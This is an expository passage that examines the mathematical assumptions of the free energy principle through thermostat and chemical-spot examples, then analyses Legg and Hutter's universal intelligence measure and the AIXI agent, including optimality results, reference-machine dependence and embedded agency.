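The next assumption is that the system is in a *steady state*, meaning that it keeps moving but the probability $p(z)$ of finding it in each state doesn't change over time. Unlike a candle burning down, a room with a working thermostat roughly satisfies this assumption, because its temperature varies but is at 19 degrees for about the same share of each winter week.

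The surprisal of a state is $-\ln p(z)$. A state that occurs half the time has a surprisal of 0.69, and one that occurs once in a thousand times has a surprisal of 6.9. In a steady state we can split the flow into two parts:

$$f(z)=-\Gamma\,\nabla\bigl(-\ln p(z)\bigr)+Q\,\nabla\bigl(-\ln p(z)\bigr).$$

Here $\nabla$ gives the direction in which surprisal rises fastest, $\Gamma$ is the strength of the noise and $Q$ is an antisymmetric matrix, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. The dissipative part, with $\Gamma$, pulls the system towards more probable states and offsets the scattering caused by the noise. The "solenoidal" part, with $Q$, circulates the system through equally probable states. A ball in a shaken bowl moves in both ways, sinking towards the bottom as it circles the sides. The standard version also assumes that $\Gamma$ and $Q$ are the same in every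 state, though later work relaxes this.

So far we have learned nothing about minds. We calculate a state's surprisal from how much time the system spends in it, so the system tends towards states with low surprisal by definition.

### A boundary that screens

The principle needs a boundary between the external state $e$ and the internal state $i$, made up of the sensory state $s$ and the active state $a$. The *wiring* assumption is that internal and external states never affect each other directly. The room and the thermometer can respond to $e$, $s$ and $a$ but not to the controller's state $i$, while the heater and the controller can respond to $s$, $a$ and $i$ but not to the room's state $e$.

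A separate assumption is that the sensory and active states form a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that makes the two sides statistically independent once we know its values:

$$p(e,i\mid s,a)=p(e\mid s,a)\,p(i\mid s,a).$$

For the thermostat, anyone who already knows the thermometer's reading and the heater's output would learn nothing more about the room by measuring the controller's voltage. The wiring does not guarantee this.

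The derivation also needs a restriction on circulating flow between groups of states, because otherwise the thing's average flow would include terms unrelated to its own surprisal. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) require that no such flow link the internal and active states to the external and sensory ones. An earlier, stricter version allowed none between any of the four groups.

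### Reading internal states as beliefs

For each blanket state $b=(s,a)$, there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. The *map* assumption is that each average internal state goes with only one distribution. This lets us treat the internal state as encoding a belief about the outside. For example, a voltage of 2 might stand for "the room is probably a degree too warm".

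Call the encoded belief $q(e)$. The variational free energy is

$$F=-\ln p(b)+D\bigl[q(e)\,\|\,p(e\mid b)\bigr],$$

where $D$ measures how far the encoded belief is from the correct one, the average under $q$ of $\ln\bigl(q(e)/p(e\mid b)\bigr)$. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than the surprisal of the blanket state.

For example, suppose a window is open on 20 per cent of days, and a thermometer reads "cold" on 90 per cent of the days when it is open and 10 per cent of the days when it is closed. The probability of a cold reading is 0.26, so the surprisal of that reading is 1.35. After a cold reading, the correct probability that the window is open is 69 per cent. If the internal state encodes 50 per cent instead, free energy is 1.43, and if it encodes 5 per cent, free energy is 2.29. Free energy falls towards the surprisal of 1.35 as the encoded probability approaches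 69 per cent.

The same quantity equals

$$F=E_q\bigl[-\ln p(b\mid e)\bigr]+D\bigl[q(e)\,\|\,p(e)\bigr],$$

where $E_q$ is an average under the encoded belief. The first term measures how badly the belief explains the reading, and the second how far the belief has moved from the prior. In the example, with a belief of 50 per cent, they come to 1.20 and 0.22. This form requires only the prior and the probability of each reading given each cause. Statisticians use it because the correct belief is often too hard to compute directly.

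Changing the belief can't bring free energy below 1.35 while the reading is cold, but action can lower it further by changing the reading. If someone shuts the window and the reading returns to normal, its surprisal is only 0.30. The extension of the principle to action is called active inference, and in its models both belief and action reduce free energy. Modellers represent an animal's needs as prior expectations, so an animal that "expects" a body temperature of 37 degrees acts to keep it there.

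Write $\alpha$ for the internal and active states together. The principle then says that their average flow is

$$f_\alpha\approx(Q_{\alpha\alpha}-\Gamma_{\alpha\alpha})\,\nabla_\alpha F,$$

so apart from any circulation among themselves, they move on average as if to reduce free energy. To get from this to what a system actually does, we need one more assumption, about *averaging*: that the average flow tells us how the system's most likely state changes. It is easy to overlook, because the two quantities sound the same.

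### Three thermostats

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, checked these assumptions in linear systems, where every influence is proportional to its cause. We can do the same for the thermostat. Suppose that each part drifts back to normal at a rate of 1, that each influence has a strength of 0.2, and that $\Gamma$ is 1 for every part. Leaving out the noise terms,

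$$\frac{de}{dt}=-e+0.2a,\quad \frac{ds}{dt}=-s+0.2e,\quad \frac{di}{dt}=-i+0.2s,\quad \frac{da}{dt}=-a-0.2i.$$

The heater warms the room, the room warms the thermometer, the thermometer raises the controller's voltage, and a higher voltage turns the heater down.

Let $J$ be the matrix of these coefficients and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and how far each pair varies together. In a steady state the noise adds as much spread as the flow removes, so

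$$J\Sigma+\Sigma J^{\mathsf T}+2\Gamma=0.$$

This gives one equation for each pair. For the room and the thermometer, for instance, $2\Sigma_{es}=0.2\,\Sigma_{ee}+0.2\,\Sigma_{sa}$. Solving them all, in the order room, thermometer, heater, controller, gives

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.020&0.102&0.102&0\\0.102&1.020&0&0.102\\0.102&0&1.020&-0.102\\0&0.102&-0.102&1.020\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.1&-0.1&0\\-0.1&1&0&-0.1\\-0.1&0&1&0.1\\0&-0.1&0.1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

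In a linear system with this kind of noise, two quantities are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the *inverse* covariance is zero. The entry for the room and the controller, in the top right corner, is zero, so the thermostat has a Markov blanket.

This is partly luck. If the heater's effect on the room doubles to 0.4, the entry becomes about −0.0003 rather than zero. The thermostat also fails the assumption about circulation. In $Q = J\Sigma+\Gamma$, the entry for the room and the heater is 0.102. A warmer room raises the thermometer reading and then the voltage, which turns down the heater and cools the room. A thermostat works through this circulation. Friston and colleagues list one-way loops of this kind among the exceptions to the form they require.

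The map also fails, because the same average voltage can occur with different average room temperatures. Given the readings, the average voltage is $0.1s-0.1a$ and the average room temperature is $0.1s+0.1a$. If the thermometer and the heater are both one unit above normal, the average voltage is 0 and the average room temperature is 0.2 above normal. If both are normal, the average voltage is still 0 but the average room temperature is normal, so an average voltage of 0 can't represent a single belief about the room. This thermostat has only one internal variable and two boundary variables. Aguilera and colleagues found that many linear systems with enough internal and external variables do have a suitable map.

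Now add a wire that reports the heater's output directly to the controller, so that $di/dt=-i+0.2s+0.2a$. The wiring assumption allows this. But solving the equations again gives an entry of −0.0095 for the room and the controller, so the blanket is gone. When influences are weak, Aguilera and colleagues' approximation for this entry (with $\Gamma=1$) is

$$-\tfrac14\left(C_{es}C_{is}+C_{ea}C_{ia}\right),$$

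where $C_{ea}$ is the strength with which the heater affects the room, and so on. Here it gives −0.01.

The blanket fails because we can't infer what the heater was doing a minute ago from its current output. A burst of heat a minute ago will have affected both the room and the controller, so we can still learn something about the room by measuring the voltage now.

We can satisfy both the blanket and circulation assumptions by connecting the parts in a chain, from room to thermometer to heater to controller, with every influence equally strong in both directions. The inverse covariance is then $-J$, which has a zero for every pair of parts that aren't directly connected.

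| Thermostat | Room–controller entry of the inverse covariance | Circulation between room and heater |
|---|---|---|
| One-way loop | 0 | 0.102 |
| Loop with the extra wire | −0.0095 | 0.102 |
| Two-way chain | 0 | 0 |

The chain passes, but it is useless as a thermostat. Under the wiring assumption, the room cannot affect the heater directly, and the symmetry then means that the heater cannot warm the room directly. The chain is also at equilibrium, because nothing in it circulates when each group has only one variable, and the principle is meant for systems out of equilibrium.

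Aguilera and colleagues find the same pattern in general. Weakly coupled linear systems satisfy the assumptions only in what they call "a very narrow space of parameters". Removing circulation between the groups requires symmetric influences, though larger systems can still have circulation inside each group. Living things, however, depend on asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings, such as taking in food and expelling waste. They expect stronger or non-linear influences to make the assumptions harder to satisfy in most cases, but leave this to future work.

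### What the defenders granted

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai had already observed in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) that neither the wiring condition nor the blanket condition implies the other. They were examining the principle as Friston presented it in 2013. Friston and colleagues replied that some of the critics' observations "are correct and none confound the FEP" (free energy principle). They agreed that the two conditions are separate, said that the principle applies only where both hold, and acknowledged that early formulations had not made this explicit.

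That is a reasonable repair, but it narrows the range of systems the principle covers. A reader of the 2013 version could have thought that sparse connections were enough for a Markov blanket. After the reply, anyone applying the principle has to check whether a given system has one.

Biehl and colleagues also noted that the gap between free energy and surprisal can be arbitrarily large. Friston and colleagues answered that its size doesn't matter as long as it is about the same everywhere, since adding 100 metres to every height on a map doesn't change which way is downhill. They conceded that nothing guarantees a constant gap. They also said the principle is not that systems settling into a steady state minimise variational free energy, only that we can always read them as roughly carrying out approximate Bayesian inference. This is much harder to refute, because it is a claim about the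 descriptions available to us.

Aguilera and colleagues' other objection was that a system's average rate of change can differ from the rate of change of its average. This happens in the two-way chain, even though it satisfies both the blanket and circulation assumptions. Suppose that the thermometer reads 1 above normal and the heater is at its usual output. The most likely room temperature is then 0.2 above normal. The room's average flow, or rate of change, is $-0.2+0.2\times1=0$, so according to the free energy gradient nothing should change. But the thermometer is drifting back at a rate of 0.96, which makes the most likely room temperature fall at a rate of 0.19.

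In simulations of larger systems, the most likely external state and the path implied by the average flow diverged even when the noise was very small. To a first approximation, the two matched only in a noise-free system whose agent observes its surroundings without affecting them.

Friston and colleagues had already said that the inference interpretation "emerges only in expectation", as when neuroscientists average a brain's responses to many repetitions of the same sound. Aguilera and colleagues think this doesn't help enough. They compare it to saying that a population of organisms maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal will do next, because that depends on its history. They also describe a two-variable system that spirals in towards rest while its average flow points outwards.

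Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts the critics' mathematics but denies that it refutes the principle. He says that a linear system, on average, settles to a fixed point, so the principle is not very informative about it "because linear systems are not interesting". He expects the principle to be most informative for non-linear or chaotic systems. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, acknowledge an ambiguity that the critics had found in the equations for the most likely state, but say that the critics misinterpreted surprisal and free energy.

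Sakthivadivel's reply would be stronger if someone had shown that the assumptions hold more widely in non-linear systems. We can check them exactly in linear systems, and a principle for all things should at least hold for the simple ones. He conjectured that describing whole histories instead of momentary states would fix the problem.

### From moments to histories

The thermostat with the extra wire shows why this could work. Its blanket failed because the room and the controller both carried traces of the heater's past. If we know the heater's entire past output, and the thermometer's, then neither trace tells us anything new about the other side. Write $e_\tau$ for the room's whole history, and likewise for the rest. Then

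$$p(e_\tau,i_\tau\mid b_\tau)=p(e_\tau\mid b_\tau)\,p(i_\tau\mid b_\tau).$$

This follows from the wiring alone. It doesn't require a steady state, symmetry or any condition on circulation, so the one-way loop and the thermostat with the extra wire both qualify.

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) say that the debate led to an "explicit acknowledgment" that the steady-state version covers only objects that interact sparsely or weakly with their environment. They add that a system whose dynamics have a blanket structure generally does not have one in its steady-state probabilities. In their view, the move to histories resolved several of the mathematical objections, including the objection that the principle required assumptions about the steady state.

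It does require each boundary variable to respond directly to only one side, as the thermometer does to the room and the heater to the controller. Beck and Ramstead write their equations more generally, so that a boundary variable may respond to both. For example, people can push a swing door from either side. If we know that the door hasn't moved and that someone is pushing it from the kitchen, we can infer that someone is pushing back from the dining room. Knowing that the door hasn't moved makes the two sides dependent. Statisticians call a variable like this a collider, and knowing its whole history doesn't remove the dependence.

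The larger problem is that blankets become too easy to find. Beck and Ramstead say that every microscopic element has one at every moment, so having a blanket can't be what makes something an object. Older work also required the blanket to stay in the same place or consist of the same parts. This excludes flames, which constantly replace their matter, but includes any arbitrary stretch of the fuse that a flame is burning down. Beck and Ramstead therefore add an outside principle, Occam's razor, by which a modeller should choose the boundaries that give the simplest account of the whole system.

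They built an algorithm that does this by labelling each part of a system as object, boundary or environment, and letting the labels change over time. They trained it on 200 simulated flames moving along a fuse, and it usually labelled the burning zone as the object. Sometimes it labelled the burnt part as the object instead, though those solutions scored worse. The variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, while the flame's internal variable tracked the heat released.

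Other results depended more on interpretation. In one solution for Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging balls, the moving ball counted as part of the environment when it swung on the left and as the object when it swung on the right. Beck and Ramstead say that the algorithm can't yet be relied on for prediction, but that their demonstrations settle empirically whether the framework can model things with moving boundaries. The demonstrations do show that it can, but only in the sense that the framework can describe such things.

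### Testing a blanket on chemical spots

Until recently, nobody seems to have directly checked a Markov blanket in a system that looks alive. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated two chemicals that react and spread across a surface. One is a fuel that flows in from outside, and the other is an activator that uses the fuel to make more of itself. At some settings, the activator gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for fuel and die. The grid was 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a typical spot had a radius of about 21 pixels.

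For each spot, Pearson measured the average concentration of activator in the core and in a ring 24 pixels wide just outside the edge. He treated the flux, the net amount of each of the two chemicals crossing the edge, as the blanket. If the flux were a blanket, the core and the ring would be independent given the flux. The main run gave 96,315 observations of spots from 500 snapshots, and he repeated the linear test on thousands of separate runs.

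The core and the ring had a correlation of −0.240, which fell only to −0.190 after allowing for flux. This removes about 38 per cent of the variance they share. A more sensitive measure also detects non-linear dependence, in units called nats, where zero means independence:

| What we know about the boundary | Dependence between core and ring (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux of both chemicals | 0.130 |
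| Concentration of both chemicals at the edge | 0.061 |

Conditioning on the flux increased the dependence by 73 per cent. Pearson attributes this to flux being a collider, like the swing door, because it depends on the difference between the concentrations inside and outside. Conditioning on the concentration at the edge removed only about a fifth of the dependence. A different method of outlining the spots gave a similar increase with flux, from 0.086 to 0.148.

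Pearson then measured the dependence between each spot's core and a ring beyond a band around the spot, to find how much of the surroundings one would have to know. With flux alone, the dependence was 0.173 nats. Adding summaries of the band reduced it to 0.092 nats when the band was 8 pixels thick, 0.032 at 16 pixels, and about zero at 24. So a blanket does exist, but it is about as thick as the spot's radius.

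A control experiment shows that such a blanket does not distinguish a spot from its surroundings. Pearson drew circles of the same size where there was no spot and repeated the measurements. Bands around these empty circles screened even better, and 16 pixels were enough. Any patch of a substance that spreads by diffusion will have such a blanket, because influences have to pass through the neighbouring patch. The spots differed only in that their dependence reached slightly further.

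He also computed a free energy for the spots, which rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards. Across 689 divisions, it correlated at 0.934 with a much cruder quantity, how far the spot's profile was from the average profile, so the rise and fall need not be a sign of life. The chemical equations contain no term for beliefs, and Pearson notes that the free energy calculation is the same whether or not a spot is inferring anything.

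The test is limited because the simulation has no random noise, whereas the principle assumes some. Pearson also tried only one region of one model and used averages in place of every detail of the interior and exterior. Because the test looked at single moments, the results don't refute the version about histories. The flux might not qualify as a blanket under that version either, because it would still respond to both sides. The experiment does show that the blanket condition is a substantive claim, since it can fail for a boundary chosen in advance.

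### Two claims under one name

Critics had already worried about boundaries chosen after the fact. Pearson cites Vicente Raja and colleagues, who in 2021 described a "Markov blanket trick" in which imposing a suitable partition on any system lets you redescribe its behaviour as inference. He also cites Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, who argued that the literature conflates two kinds of blanket: a pattern of statistical independence that a modeller finds in probabilities, and a boundary through which influences actually pass. The thermostat with the extra wire has the second kind but not the first, at least at any single moment.

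Andrews defends the principle as only mathematics, which completely answers the complaint about falsifiability. Beck and Ramstead take a similar view, calling the principle a modelling method and saying that a good tautology is a good starting point for a definition. Friston and colleagues describe the derivation on its own as "just a theoretical exercise" that becomes more interesting when someone specifies a particular model and uses it to build a system.

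Evolutionary theory organises much of biology, even though "the fittest survive" sounds empty if fitness just means survival. A defender of the free energy principle might argue that it can be useful in the same way. But biologists can measure fitness in advance. They can predict that pale moths will become rarer on dark trees because birds see them more easily, and then count the moths. To do the same with the free energy principle, researchers would have to fix the boundary, the prior expectations and the encoding of beliefs before watching the system. Otherwise, the comparison with natural selection shows only that the principle's vocabulary is useful.

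Describing an ordinary thermostat as an agent, or as having beliefs, adds nothing to its switching rule. A description in terms of beliefs would be useful for a system that combined several unreliable sensors if it predicted how the system would respond when one sensor became noisier. That prediction would come from the particular model, and another theory of how systems combine evidence might make the same one.

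Beck and Ramstead propose something similar for objects. They say that the existing literature treats minimising surprise as a tautology about things, and they want to use it as a test of labels. Calling something a proton is useful because we then know its charge and mass, and can predict what it will do. A label that doesn't reduce our uncertainty about anything is meaningless. This gives the principle some content, but the surprise is now the scientist's, so the label "proton" can pass the test without protons having beliefs.

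The general version and the version with content can therefore coincide only for a particular system that someone has shown to meet the conditions. The claim about histories is true of the thermostat with the extra wire, but it would be false if warm air from the room reached the controller's circuit directly, because the room would then influence the controller without going through the boundary. The claim is only about which parts influence which, and an engineer would establish it by inspecting the thermostat. To conclude that the controller has beliefs about the room, we would also need a map from its voltages to those beliefs, and evidence that the voltages change as the beliefs should.

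## Universal intelligence and the AIXI agent

The free energy principle is meant to describe what every thing does, whereas universal intelligence is a way of grading agents. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed experts' definitions of intelligence and drew from them a common idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted to measure this ability in people, dogs, flies and robots on one scale.

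Legg and Hutter took the "wide range" of environments to be the largest set they thought reasonable, which is every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This includes chess, games of chance and, as far as anyone has shown, the physical universe. Because the set is infinite, they can't give every environment equal weight, so they give more weight to simpler ones.

### The shortest program

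They measure simplicity by the shortest-program length $K$ that Armstrong and Mindermann also used. It is called Kolmogorov complexity, and for a string of bits $x$ it is

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p):U(p)=x\}.$$

Here $p$ is a binary program, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is a universal computer, which can simulate any other computer. Legg and Hutter call $U$ the reference machine.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, but the record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

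The preference for simplicity is Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives those four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$, and it gives 58 for $k = 5$. Examiners mark 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

### A score for any policy

An environment $\mu$ gives the agent observations and rewards, and its complexity $K(\mu)$ is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Let $V_\mu^\pi$ be the total reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect there. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The universal intelligence of the agent is then

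$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

A 10-bit environment therefore has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth.

In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses "up" or "down" and earns a reward only when it switches. An agent that chooses at random collects half the available reward on average. An agent that remembers which choice has earned the most, but not which it made last, can't learn to alternate. In another example, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward. After climbing, it slides down and gets a larger reward. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice, but an agent that considers only its next reward will always rest.

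An agent that remembers more or looks further ahead therefore tends to score higher, as it should. An agent specialised for one complex task tends to score low. Suppose the shortest program for chess were 2,000 bits long (a made-up figure). Perfect chess would then add at most $2^{-2000}$ to an agent's score, and learning to use the slide would add vastly more. Legg and Hutter accept that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, and they wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

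The score depends only on the policy. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table, and many people feel that it would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that if a system succeeds across a huge range of problems, they don't care how it does so. Their measure therefore doesn't describe what agents contain. It doesn't predict how they behave either, since a thermostat and a person each get a score whatever they do. No observation could refute it, so the only question is whether its rankings are worth having.

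### The agent with the highest score

AIXI is the agent that maximises $\Upsilon$. Hutter had defined it some years earlier, and the measure grew out of that work. Let $a$ stand for actions and $e$ for percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward $r$. At step $k$ of a life that lasts $m$ steps, AIXI chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(e_1\dots e_m\mid a_1\dots a_m).$$

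The last sum in the formula is the prediction. AIXI considers every computable environment, starts with weights that favour the simple ones, and multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment assigned to what has happened so far. If an environment ruled out something AIXI has seen, its weight becomes zero. The rest of the formula plans by working through every possible future, assuming that AIXI will also choose the best action at each later step. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because it will try something new whenever it expects the information to bring more reward later than it gives up now.

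"Best" here means best on average. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty \$10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, any sensible agent says yes, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who does. An agent not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. AIXI would probably be shot, because the simplest explanation of the first twelve rounds is that saying yes earns the note.

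### What the optimality theorems prove

AIXI has the highest score because of how Hutter defined it. Proofs that it is optimal in other senses are more interesting, but some of them show less than they seem to.

One standard of optimality is Pareto optimality. A policy meets it if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI meets this standard, but in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy does too.

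To see why, suppose an agent always says no to the banknotes and a rival does better in the ordinary version of the game. At some point the rival must say yes where our agent says no. Some computable environment is identical up to that point, then gives the maximum reward for "no" and no reward ever again for "yes". The rival does worse there, so it hasn't beaten our agent everywhere. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment like this in which the rival does worse. These environments can be very simple, so the problem remains even for much smaller sets of environments.

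Hutter also proposed a "balanced" version, which weighs gains in some environments against losses in others. But Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a policy is optimal in this sense if and only if it has the highest universal intelligence, so this version is equivalent to the original definition.

A third and more substantive result is a theorem, cited by Legg and Hutter, that AIXI converges to the best possible performance wherever a general agent could do so. Their examples include prediction problems and "ergodic" decision problems, in which an agent can always get from one situation to any other. The theorem assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes in every environment it considers possible, but the set of all computable environments includes some where a single mistake is fatal.

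### Two machines and two rankings

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, but only up to an additive constant. If a 100-bit program (about a dozen typed characters) lets machine $V$ simulate machine $U$, then no string's complexity on $V$ can exceed its complexity on $U$ by more than 100 bits. Mathematicians often ignore this constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the string.

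In the intelligence measure, however, the constant is in an exponent. Suppose that two agents score the same everywhere except in two games:

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's reward | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second agent's reward | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Complexity on machine $U$ | 50 bits | 150 bits |
| Complexity on machine $V$ | 150 bits | 50 bits |

On machine $U$, game A has $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times the weight of game B. The first agent leads by $0.8\times(2^{-50}-2^{-150})$, and game B makes practically no difference. On machine $V$, the second agent leads by the same amount. Both machines are universal, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either.

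Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change the ranking. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but they say nobody has found an elegant way to choose the right machine. Their expectation is plausible for machines that a computer scientist might naturally choose, since few would choose one that describes chess in 5 bits and addition in 500. But restricting the choice to such machines makes the universal measure depend on somebody's judgement of what is natural.

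The choice of reference machine affects AIXI's behaviour as well as its score. Leike and Hutter found universal priors that make AIXI behave badly. This could happen to a delivery robot that gets 20 per cent of the maximum reward for sitting by the door and would get all of it for making deliveries. The robot considers only two hypotheses, the truth and a "trap" in which leaving the door ends all reward forever. If its reference machine describes the trap in 1 bit and the truth in 4, the trap starts out eight times as probable, at 89 per cent. The expected reward for leaving is then 11 per cent of the maximum, so the robot stays. While it stays, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so it never learns that the trap isn't real. Yet no agent scores higher on the intelligence measure based on that machine.

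*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls such beliefs dogmatic. It proves that, for the kind of agent it studies, any deterministic policy is the best response to some set of dogmatic beliefs, in any environment. So a strange enough prior can justify any behaviour, as the all-or-nothing utility function could.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own estimates justify. With Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The robot would eventually try a delivery. Such agents can provably come to act optimally in every environment they consider, but Meulemans and colleagues point out an unsettling part of the reason: exploration may incapacitate an agent, and every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect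 anything.

### Every function on three inputs

A more sweeping objection is that no learner can be better than any other in general. Bruce Edmonds argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, which we can check by hand in a small case. Let a function assign 0 or 1 to each of three inputs. A learner sees the first two values and has to predict the third. One learner predicts that the second value will repeat, and the other predicts that it will change:

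| First | Second | Third | "Repeat" | "Change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, and no other rule would do better. Whatever the first two values are, exactly two functions fit them, and these differ on the third, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The same holds for a million inputs, because for every function on which a learner predicts the next value correctly, there is another with the same earlier values on which it is wrong.

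Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes every function has the same weight, so it doesn't apply to their measure, which weights functions unequally. Suppose the two constant functions, 000 and 111, each have a probability of 30 per cent and the other six share the remaining 40 per cent equally. "Repeat" is then right 73 per cent of the time and "change" 27 per cent.

This answers the theorem, but the choice of weights then has to be justified. Giving every function equal weight amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to the future, since each new value is then independent of the earlier ones. Almost all functions on a large number of inputs are also incompressible noise. The problems that people care about are much more predictable. For instance, Legg and Hutter cite a figure of about 1 bit per character for how well people can predict English text. Random strings of letters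 and spaces would need nearly 5 bits per character. So the no free lunch theorem is no reason to doubt that some learners are better than others in our world.

It doesn't follow that Legg and Hutter's weights are right, because a world can have plenty of structure without favouring whatever has the shortest program on a particular machine. The theorem does show that no learner is good without assumptions about its problems, and in universal intelligence those assumptions are in the choice of reference machine.

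### What nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute $K$. Suppose a 5,000-bit program could. We could add a short loop that goes through all strings in order, stops at the first one with a complexity above a million, and prints it. The whole program would be less than 6,000 bits long, which is a contradiction, because no program shorter than a million bits can print a string that complex.

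Legg and Hutter think a definition can be good even if nobody can compute it. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern at all, although in practice they can test only for particular patterns. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could have built an obviously regular sequence that passed them all.

For a practical test, they suggest sampling environments and replacing $K$ with a measure that also counts running time. Leonid Levin's version adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program, so a 100-bit program that runs for $2^{50}$ steps counts as 150 bits. José Hernández-Orallo had already used this measure to build the C-Test, in which people continue sequences such as "a, d, g, j" (complexity 9, answer "m"). But the C-Test measures only prediction, not action.

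AIXI would be infeasible to run even if $K$ were computable, because it considers every possible future when it plans. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible percepts at each step, 20 steps allow $10^{40}$ possible histories, and AIXI would have to evaluate each of them under every hypothesis.

### An agent outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. A real machine is part of the world it acts on. If it drops a weight on its own processor, its policy changes or ends, and AIXI's formalism cannot express this. Researchers call the problem of describing an agent inside its environment embedded agency.

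AIXI's incomputability makes the problem worse. Its hypotheses include only computable environments, but an environment that contains AIXI isn't computable. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis for a world that contains another agent like itself, however much evidence it receives.

The obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions and everything else as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this "joint AIXI" and say that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it fails. They tested it in one of the simplest possible environments, where the reward at each step equals the action, 0 or 1.

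Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly. If the copying rule takes 20 bits, AIXI's mixture of hypotheses gives the whole record of rewards a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, however long the record gets. The probabilities of the individual rewards multiply to at least that figure, so they must approach 1. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the actions well, even if it predicts rewards poorly. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives the whole record of rewards falls towards zero.

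An adversary has to choose those actions, whereas joint AIXI chooses its own, and nobody knows whether it would ever fail this way by itself. Some programs stop printing after a while, so the mixture's probabilities can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 at each step partly fixes the problem, because joint AIXI then learns any deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. Whether it could also learn environments that involve chance is an open question.

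One can read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which extends AIXI from rewards to other utility functions. One action always gives a reward of 1, and the other is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or kill the agent. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth two thirds. But Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It comes from programs that stop producing output, and a program might stop for reasons unrelated to the agent's death.

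Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012, with a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. The model seems to capture every difficulty of being embedded, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues, a Google team that includes Hutter, propose the most ambitious fix. Their agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each containing the agent and its surroundings. Such an agent is uncertain about its own policy, and its actions give it evidence about the rest of the world.

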